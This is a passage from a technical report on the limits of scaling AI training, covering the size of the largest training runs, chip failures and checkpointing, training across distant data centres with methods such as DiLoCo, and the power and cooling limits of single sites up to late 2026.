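Companies no longer publish most of these figures, so larger runs may well exist. *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos with around 10^27 FLOP. If he is right, the date moves forward to late 2028. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that SpaceX was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters in April 2026, but SpaceX had still not released Grok 5 in early December.

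Most new models take much less computation to train than the record. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, because Kaplan's figure covers only most of the models.

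Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve performance held these runs back, so data movement doesn't seem to have been the cause. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had around 500,000 in total at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. Training runs also compete for chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2. According to 新智元, it was training seven models at once in April 2026, and it also supplies computing to Anthropic under an agreement that covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs.

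A site large enough to test the forecast may exist by the end of 2027. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have enough computing power by then for over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month. At about 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, that comes to roughly 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in three months. But Lee's figure describes many separate runs, and a single run of the same total size would have to overcome all the bottlenecks above.

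Hardware has also changed since 2024. A GB300's connection to the building's network is twice as fast as that of the simulated H100, but its peak 8-bit arithmetic is 2.5 times as fast, so its network is slightly slower relative to its arithmetic. NVLink now joins 72 chips instead of eight, which brings present machines closer to the hypothetical cluster with NVLink speeds everywhere. This suggests that their efficient limit lies between 2 × 10^28 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, even with the baseline batch sizes. Latencies are still measured in microseconds, so new hardware has done little to move the barrier near 10^31 FLOP.

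Longer runs would also postpone the problem. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic because chips and methods keep improving. The limit grows with the square of the training time, so training for nine months instead of three would raise it about ninefold.

The forecast of trouble in three years looks too early, probably by at least a year, mainly because the largest known runs have grown more slowly than expected and batches can probably be larger. No publicly reported run has yet been big enough to show whether utilisation falls as predicted.

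### Failures and checkpoints

The simulations assume that chips never fail. Bostrom lists reliability among the advantages of computer hardware, and a single chip is very reliable, but one failure can stop an ordinary training run because all the chips wait for one another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe failures in clusters of a million GPUs or more as a serious but probably manageable challenge, and Epoch AI doesn't see them as a fundamental limit.

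If failures are independent, their number rises in proportion to the number of parts. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips has about 55 failures a day, or one every 26 minutes.

Engineers limit the damage by restarting from the last saved state, or checkpoint, and repeating the work done since then. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means repeating more work. If C is the time it takes to save a checkpoint, M the mean time between failures and T the interval between checkpoints, the fraction of time lost is roughly:

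C/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, because a failure comes halfway through an interval on average. The total is smallest when:

T = √(2 × C × M)

The computer scientist John Young published this formula in 1974. If saving takes one minute and a failure occurs every three hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. The run then loses about 5% of its time to saving and another 5% to repeated work. If failures come every 30 minutes, the best interval falls to about 8 minutes and the total loss rises to 26%. These losses don't include restart time. If restarting took ten minutes, the run would also stop for ten minutes after every thirty minutes of work.

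*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 H100s. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Even so, the run spent more than 90% of the time on useful training and needed significant manual intervention only three times.

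At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted every 30 minutes, and the 2.5 million H100s at the efficient limit would be interrupted every 73 seconds. If saving a checkpoint took a minute, the larger run would make hardly any progress. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., 2024), which studied failures in two of Meta's research clusters, similarly projected a failure every 1.8 hours with 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes with 131,072.

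Faster checkpoints help, and so does keeping a copy of the run's state in other servers' memory, so the chips can reload it quickly. Another solution is to avoid stopping the whole run. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes training on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, with hardware failures several times an hour. When part of the system failed, the rest continued at about 97% of normal speed while the faulty part recovered. Switching to the remaining hardware took tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more to wait for replacement machines. The TPUs were computing for 93.4% of the whole run.

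This is slightly better than Meta's figure despite more frequent failures, so engineers have so far kept up with growing clusters. A run with a failure every minute or so would still need much faster recovery, or failures that affect less of the system.

### Silent errors

Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong results. Engineers call this silent data corruption, because no error message appears. It is especially troublesome in data-parallel training, because the all-reduce adds one chip's bad gradient to the total and sends that total to every copy of the model. Later checkpoints also contain the damage, so restarting from the latest one doesn't remove it.

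Meta attributed six of its 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption. This counts only the cases that staff noticed. Small errors may do no harm, since gradients are already noisy, but a very large wrong number can ruin a training run.

Repeating a calculation can expose the fault if the software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give exactly the same result on healthy chips. For Gemini 2.5, Google's system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the chips' intermediate results. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and about 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, which is roughly one in every 6,700 steps overall. The system usually identified the faulty chips within minutes, whereas the search could take many hours in earlier large runs. Repeating only suspicious steps takes little extra computation, but it misses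 errors small enough to look normal. The system could catch more of these by repeating every step, which would double the arithmetic.

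## Joining data centres across long distances

So far, the chips in a training run have been close together. Bostrom's claim also covers remote machines, which high-speed cables can connect to a supercomputer. How well these machines can share a job depends on how much delay in messages the job can tolerate.

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through optical fibre, because glass slows it to two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Hollow fibre, which some financial traders already use, can shorten this delay by up to about a third, but better electronics can't shorten it.

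| Route | Length of fibre | One way | There and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a campus | 2 km | 10 microseconds | 20 microseconds |
| Chicago to northern Virginia | 1,000 km | 5 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
| Across the United States | 4,000 km | 20 milliseconds | 40 milliseconds |
| Across the Atlantic | 6,000 km | 30 milliseconds | 60 milliseconds |

These are minimum times. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds (ms) between data centres in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about twice the minimum. This is probably because cables rarely run in a straight line and the equipment along the way adds delay.

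The effect on a training run depends on how engineers divide the work. Suppose they split the trillion-parameter model from the previous section, with its 120 layers and 5 million updates, between two sites 1,000 km apart. With tensor parallelism, the sites would exchange partial sums in every layer during both the forward and backward passes, or 240 times per update. At 5 ms each, these exchanges would add 69 days of waiting. With data parallelism, the sites would exchange gradients once per update, and the same 5 ms delay would add only 7 hours. NVIDIA therefore keeps tensor and expert parallelism within a site and uses data or pipeline parallelism between sites.

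Distance matters even within a site. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the speed of light as a key bottleneck, and the company gave its Fairwater data centres two storeys partly to shorten the cables.

### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) describes a design for a training run that uses 10 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, more than most single locations could supply. The design places data centres near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800 km ring of fibre connects the sites.

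The sites would hold about 51,000 racks, with 3.7 million Nvidia GB200 GPUs. At 30% utilisation, these could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times as much as the Grok 4 run. Epoch AI imagines using them to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. Each token would use 4 trillion of the parameters.

Every site processes its share of each batch, and then all the sites add up their gradients. The size of the batch determines how often they have to do this:

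2,000 trillion tokens / 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million updates

100 days / 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

Epoch AI allows synchronisation to add at most 5% to the training time, which leaves about a quarter of a second per update. Latency uses little of this. At 5 microseconds per kilometre, a signal takes 24 ms to travel 4,800 km, and the switches at all 23 sites together add less than a millisecond.

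Moving the data takes longer. At 16 bits each, 72 trillion gradients come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). The sites pass the gradients around the ring in both directions at once, so each link carries roughly one full set each way. At 6 petabits per second, this takes about 190 ms, and latency brings the total to about 220 ms. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic carries a thirtieth as much data per second as one of these links.

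Such a network would still be cheap compared with the data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and its installation would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the $90 billion it would cost to build the data centres, and the racks would cost another $150 billion.

This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the transceivers that convert electrical signals into light. With channels of 800 gigabits per second, the 23 links would need about 345,000 transceivers. At $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion. That is only about 4% of the construction cost, so the network still seems affordable.

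The assumed batch size is much less certain. Epoch AI extrapolated it from research suggesting that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data. The table shows what happens with smaller batches if the model, the network and the 100 days of computing stay the same.

| Batch size in tokens | Where the figure comes from | Time per update | Added by synchronisation |
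|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | Epoch AI's extrapolation | 4.8 seconds | 5% |
| 280 million | The formula of Zhang and colleagues | 1.2 seconds | 18% |
| 63 million | The largest batch in DeepSeek V3's training | 0.27 seconds | 81% |

These delay estimates assume that the chips do nothing while the gradients travel. A site could instead send the gradients for the last layers while still calculating those for earlier layers, which would reduce the delay. A faster network would also help, but with the smallest batch, latency alone would still add 9%.

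Epoch AI also assumes that engineers can co-ordinate the chips within each site. The run would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, close to the 7 × 10^28 at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected mixture-of-experts models on H100s to become inefficient. Joining distant sites might therefore not be the hardest problem.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large site if they can get enough power for it. Long links add parts that can fail, and they complicate scheduling and checkpoints. The builders would also need permits in many states and skilled workers at 23 sites. A single site leaves more room for new training methods, because any method that works across distant sites will also work at one site, while some methods that work at one site may not work across several. Epoch AI expects companies to spread out mainly when they want more than 10 GW.

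### Synchronising less often

Sites with slower connections can exchange updates less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Arthur Douillard and others at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site starts with the same parameters and trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of updates, called inner steps. The sites then average their changes and use the result to update the shared model in a single outer step. Every site copies the new parameters and starts again.

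Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00. After 100 inner steps, it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other, so the average change is −0.08. Simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo instead treats the average change like a gradient. The outer step has its own learning rate, which scales the change, and momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Douillard's group found that this method produced much better models than simple averaging.

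With 100 inner steps, the sites synchronise a hundredth as often, so they send about a hundredth as much data. But their copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the final model differs from the one ordinary training would produce.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared DiLoCo, using 30 inner steps, with ordinary data-parallel training. The table shows the difference in the model's loss, or prediction error. A minus sign means DiLoCo had the lower loss.

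| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

For the largest models, DiLoCo reduced total communication more than a hundredfold, partly because it worked well with larger batches. The loss penalty was smaller for larger models, although with four copies it was no lower at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion. The comparison with ordinary training also slightly favours DiLoCo. Charles and colleagues found that adding outer steps to a single copy, with no distance involved, also beat ordinary training. Compared with that single copy, two copies did slightly worse at 2.4 billion parameters and equally well at 10 billion.

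The penalty grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from these results that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to training with 1.5 times less computing. If the trend continued, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computing as ordinary training to match its performance. This extrapolates far beyond eight copies, but it suggests that DiLoCo is better suited to a few large sites than to thousands of small ones.

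Waiting longer between exchanges can also make the model worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment in which two machines trained a small language model. With 128 inner steps between exchanges, they transferred 94 gigabytes (GB) and reached a perplexity, another measure of prediction error, of 35.35. With 512 steps, they transferred 23.6 GB, but perplexity rose to 36.37. Ordinary training reached 34.13 and transferred 200,000 GB. Synchronising 128 times less often wouldn't by itself cut the data transferred 2,000-fold, so the ordinary run must have differed in some other way too.

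The original DiLoCo sends the whole model at once, so the link is idle most of the time and then overloaded. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the model into fragments and sends them one at a time while the chips continue training. The sites still have to keep pace with one another, so one broken machine can delay the rest.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each site trains at its own speed and sends fragments to a central program. The program can update the shared model after receiving fragments from one site, but it usually waits briefly for others, and it gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens. A site that breaks down can later copy the current state from a healthy one.

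They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters, using eight copies. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0% on text tests, compared with 67.8% for ordinary training, and 55.3% on image tests, compared with 56.2%. These differences are small, but the models were also small by current standards.

The savings in bandwidth were much larger. Douillard and colleagues simulated eight data centres that spend one second computing each update. To keep the chips busy 95% of the time, ordinary training needed 198 gigabits per second, while the new method needed 3.3. Compressing the numbers exchanged between data centres from 16 bits to 4 reduced the new method's requirement to 0.84. In a separate test, compressing to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09%, but compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

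The method also reduces the time lost to chip failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, eight separate groups spent 88% of their time on useful work. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the research, compares this with 27% for ordinary training that has to stop whenever a chip fails. A better comparison is the 58% that ordinary training achieved when it could continue on the remaining chips, as Google's system did for Gemini 2.5.

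*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes synchronisation further. The copies mix their parameters only approximately and never have to match exactly. In experiments, the method learned about as well as DiLoCo and tolerated communication failures better.

### Training across real data centres

Companies already train leading models in more than one building. According to *multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, Google divided the training of its first Gemini model among groups of 4,096 TPUs. Each group held one copy of the model, and the groups synchronised within and between data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were also trained in several data centres.

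The companies haven't published the distances. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps on one campus. These runs show that a leading model can be trained across several buildings, but they are weak evidence that the buildings can be in different states.

NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn is better evidence about distance. The company trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data centre and then with half of the GPUs in each city. Training across the two cities ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, and utilisation fell only from 51% to 49%.

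Each data centre first added up its own gradients, so only the totals had to cross the long link. The software cut these totals into pieces and sent them while the GPUs were still computing. NVIDIA sells the hardware for such systems, and the test used only 3,072 GPUs, while the largest sites have hundreds of thousands. Still, the test shows that training across 1,000 km need not be much slower, even with ordinary data parallelism.

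Microsoft plans to do this on a much larger scale. It has linked its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fibre and attributes the distance between the sites to the availability of land and power.

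*Multicluster training* quotes a Microsoft executive who put the network's capacity at up to 400 terabits per second. This is a fifteenth of what each link in Epoch AI's design carries, but it would be enough for present models. If two sites used all of it, they could exchange 16-bit gradients for a trillion parameters in about 40 ms.

Microsoft says the sites can work together on one training job, but it has not named a model trained across both or published how efficiently they do this. The network may be useful even without such a job. Microsoft says training now includes several kinds of work, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which it can assign to different sites.

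Google DeepMind has also used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was about as fast as with all the chips in one data centre. Douillard reports it was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods, but the research paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would reserve more bandwidth.

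### Training over the public internet

Home internet connections are far slower. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years at a typical consumer upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Projects that train over the internet therefore synchronise infrequently and heavily compress the data they exchange. Most of their computing comes from professional GPUs rather than home computers.

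The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers with a total of 112 H100s. The servers worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising, so communication took up about 16% of the run.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs could join or leave during the run. A program tested whether each participant's contribution improved the model, and a blockchain system rewarded useful work.

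The participants synchronised after every 30 inner steps. From each block of 4,096 changes, they sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That comes to 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send the whole block at 32 bits per number. Each participant kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to later rounds. This may be why 2-bit values worked here, although they caused serious damage in the Decoupled DiLoCo test.

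templarresearch, in *checkpoint one*, reports that communication added only 6% during a training run on Templar, the network of the company behind Covenant-72B. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models used different data and training methods. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so matching it shows that internet training can produce a competent model, not that it can keep up with the best.

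Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total, which matches the gap Epoch AI reported in December 2025 between the largest training runs conducted over the internet and the leading runs overall. Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while leading runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

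Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because it would be hard to gather enough chips. The largest active network it found had about 1/300 of the useful computing power of a leading data centre. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, has been the largest of its kind. At its peak it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4.

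Bitcoin is a more encouraging precedent, since its operators have built about $30 billion worth of infrastructure. The same amount would buy an AI site of roughly one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Based on these examples, Epoch AI thinks networks of computers joined over the internet could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold in the coming years, but it doesn't expect them to catch up this decade. Companies that can afford large data centres have little reason to train over the internet instead.

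### Which jobs tolerate distance

Distance matters little when copies of a model answer separate requests. A user 4,000 km from the data centre waits an extra 40 ms for messages to travel there and back, while current services often take seconds to produce the first word of an answer.

Reinforcement learning also tolerates distance well. Remote machines can independently generate rollouts, which are the model's attempts at a problem, and send back only text and scores. They also need updated copies of the model, but in asynchronous training they can keep using a version two to five updates old while a new one arrives. A new copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes about eight and a half minutes to arrive over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

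Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a model of that size, with rollouts from more than 800 machines. Generating the rollouts took four times as much computing power as the training itself, so most of the work could be done far away. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, though it isn't clear whether the distributed method was the cause. Epoch AI expects that much of the computing in a real 10 GW cluster would go to rollouts and synthetic data, which would make distance less of a problem than in Epoch's design.

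Training that synchronises after every update is more easily disrupted, because a delay on one link can leave every GPU waiting. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, nevertheless considers training across regions necessary at the scale his company is planning. He told Microsoft's news site that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because no other company had reached that scale.

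## Power, cooling and supply limits on a single site

Companies join distant data centres mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Even so, single sites have grown very quickly. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1 in Memphis, now owned by SpaceX, with the computing power of about 100,000 H100s. By late November 2026 the nearby Colossus 2 had almost fifteen times as much.

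### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates the IT power and computing power of each large AI data centre. IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI expresses computing power in H100-equivalents, calculated as the site's total peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of one H100, about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The table gives the estimates from late November 2026.

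| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

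New Carlisle ranks second in power but third in computing, because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium chips, which do about a third less arithmetic per watt than the chips at the other four sites.

The order also changes within weeks. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first, with 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW. Some of the changes come from revised estimates rather than new chips. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had 760,000 H100-equivalents. In mid-November, Epoch AI's top five did not include Prometheus, even though the fifth-place site had only 637,000. By the end of the month, Prometheus was back with 770,000.

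These figures are for installed capacity. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. Colossus 2 extends from Tennessee into Mississippi, and according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*, SpaceX plans to use one of the two newest sites there for training and the other for inference.

### How to measure a data centre from above

Few owners publish such figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff estimate them from satellite images, permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses becomes heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building shows roughly how much power the building can use. Staff count the cooling units, estimate the capacity of each from its size and its fans, and calculate:

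IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. Their total cooling capacity was 210.5 MW according to the model, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit document implied.

If Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the power each one needs, which is more reliable. Usually it doesn't know, so it has to guess the type of chip from what the owner has been buying and work out the number of chips from the site's power.

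Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle led Colossus 2 by only a factor of 1.1 in early November, so their ranking was uncertain. Larger errors are possible. The model once estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because staff had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

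The database covered 99 sites in late November, with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW, or 20.4 GW including overheads. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December that the database included 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller sites, but the database could also be missing a large site outside the United States.

### Three growth rates

The record for computing power at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated this in June 2026 by fitting a line to ten record-setting data points. When it randomly varied their sizes and dates 1,000 times, 90% of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Extending the central trend to late November gives about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, very close to the estimate for Colossus 2.

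The record for IT power has doubled more slowly, about every ten months since mid-2024, or roughly 2.3-fold growth a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The difference between the two rates implies that chips do about 40% more arithmetic per watt each year, which matches the improvement reported in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Most of the growth in the largest sites therefore comes from using more electricity rather than better chips.

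The third rate is the growth in the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The largest site has therefore grown faster than the supply of chips. It can't do so indefinitely, because it would eventually need every chip sold.

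### From the power station to the chip

A power station has to supply far more electricity than the chips use. Under Epoch AI's usual assumptions, a chip that draws 1,000 watts needs about 740 watts more for the processors, memory and network equipment around it. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to between 2,100 and 2,400 watts.

Total electricity generation is not an obvious obstacle in the largest countries. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecast that AI data centres in the United States would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US electricity output and 2.5% of China's, but 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's.

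China is also adding generating capacity much faster than the United States, with 429 GW in one year against 51 GW, according to the newsletter ruima. The gap in usable electricity is smaller, since much of the Chinese total is solar and wind power, which doesn't run all the time. Still, Fortune (2025) reported that the technology analyst Rui Ma, after touring China's AI hubs, told her followers that people there took energy for granted. Despite its plentiful electricity, China doesn't have the largest data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

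American developers often choose gas turbines for new supply because gas plants can run day and night and are relatively quick to build. Customers worldwide ordered about 103 GW of turbines in 2025, 72% more than the year before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. But manufacturers can produce only 60 to 70 GW a year.

That last figure comes from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, quoted in cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*. One of the firm's analysts put the average wait for a turbine in the United States at six years. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031. Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW and waits of three years or more, according to *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026).

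A gigawatt-scale data centre can take two years or less to build, so a turbine with a six-year wait would arrive about four years after the building was finished. More turbine factories are coming, but analysts at the bank Jefferies still expect demand in 2030 to exceed manufacturing capacity, at 129 GW a year against 111 GW.

Buying electricity from the grid avoids the wait for a turbine, but there is often a wait for a grid connection. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the time to connect a data centre in Northern Virginia rose from two years to as much as seven. Ohio's largest utility stopped accepting requests for a time.

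Power lines can limit a site that already has a connection. Oracle's Larry Ellison spoke of as many as 20 buildings in Abilene, but people involved told The Information that the Texas grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready, which would take several years. Transformers, which change the voltage between the power line and the building, are also scarce. An OpenAI manager said the company had almost considered assembling its own. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer production by 50%, but not until 2030.

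Training also makes a site's power use swing suddenly, because thousands of chips stop and start together. Power use drops when they all wait for gradients or a checkpoint, then jumps back a moment later. Meta's paper on Llama 3 describes swings of tens of megawatts on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. A run that filled a gigawatt site could cause swings of hundreds of megawatts, too fast for most power stations to match.

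A sudden loss of demand is dangerous too. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line, about 60 data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power almost simultaneously. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, found that this removed about 1,500 MW of demand. Grid voltage rose, and operators had to bring it back to normal by switching off capacitor banks, which help keep voltage up.

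### Ways around the grid

OpenAI's partners have gone furthest in building their own power stations. Cleanview counts 6.8 GW of planned generation at the sites of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. In Abilene, the developer Crusoe ordered 29 turbines derived from jet engines because they were available sooner than larger models. Another partner ordered more than 670 piston engines, with a combined output of 2.58 GW, for a site at Shackelford, Texas. Project Jupiter, the Stargate site in New Mexico, is to use 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it.

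Abilene shows the drawbacks of this approach. Crusoe finished the first two buildings in 12 months, the fastest time Cleanview had measured. But problems with power and cooling equipment shut the site down for days at a time in its first winter, and the third and fourth buildings were not finished by March 2026 as planned. That month OpenAI cancelled an expansion, which Microsoft later took over. Crusoe's chief executive said its data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips. The typical figure for a building with a grid connection is $9 billion to $11 billion.

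By Cleanview's estimate, New Carlisle was the first to pass a gigawatt, in March 2026, using grid electricity. The grid may not be faster elsewhere. Amazon had found a utility that could deliver a gigawatt, but a developer who joined the queue in Northern Virginia might have waited until the 2030s. Abilene was also only months behind. Epoch AI counted 0.3 GW in operation there in April and 824 MW of IT power in November.

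SpaceX used gas turbines to start up its Memphis sites quickly and is adding grid power later. ServerNews reports that the civil rights organisation NAACP is suing the company over 57 turbines in Mississippi, which it says SpaceX installed illegally. On 29 November, Elon Musk announced a public grid connection for nearly another gigawatt, according to Tesla Mag's *Colossus 2 doublera « d'ici 30 jours »* (2026). A week later he wrote that within about 30 days Colossus 2 would reach about twice Epoch AI's figure of 1,246 MW. His dates deserve caution because when he announced a gigawatt there in January 2026, satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 MW.

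Batteries can smooth swings in demand and keep a site running through short interruptions. SpaceX has installed Tesla Megapack batteries in Memphis, partly for this reason. GE Vernova has signed its first contract to supply a large cloud company with medium-voltage backup systems, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*.

A data centre can also offer to use much less power when the grid is short of it. Epoch AI describes arrangements in which a site does this 1% to 5% of the time, or 88 to 438 hours a year, in exchange for electricity it could not otherwise get. The owner would lose little computing, though a training run might have to pause.

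Companies can ease most of these obstacles by spending more. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. A new gas turbine costs $2 billion to $2.5 billion per gigawatt, and even at double that price it would be cheap compared with leaving the servers idle. Power shortages will therefore probably delay large sites and raise their cost, but not stop companies from building them.

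### Removing the heat

A rack of 72 Nvidia chips is a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in an ordinary data centre. All of that becomes heat. The amount of air or liquid needed to remove it follows from a simple relation:

heat per second = mass of coolant per second × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree. For water it is about 4.2 kilojoules, so a 100-kilowatt rack needs 2.4 kilograms of water a second (100 / (4.2 × 10)) if the water warms by 10 °C. That is 2.4 litres a second, roughly the flow from a dozen kitchen taps. Air has a specific heat of only 1 kilojoule and is about 800 times less dense, so the same rack would need more than 8 cubic metres of air a second. Fans would have to blow it through the front of the rack at about 6 metres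 per second.

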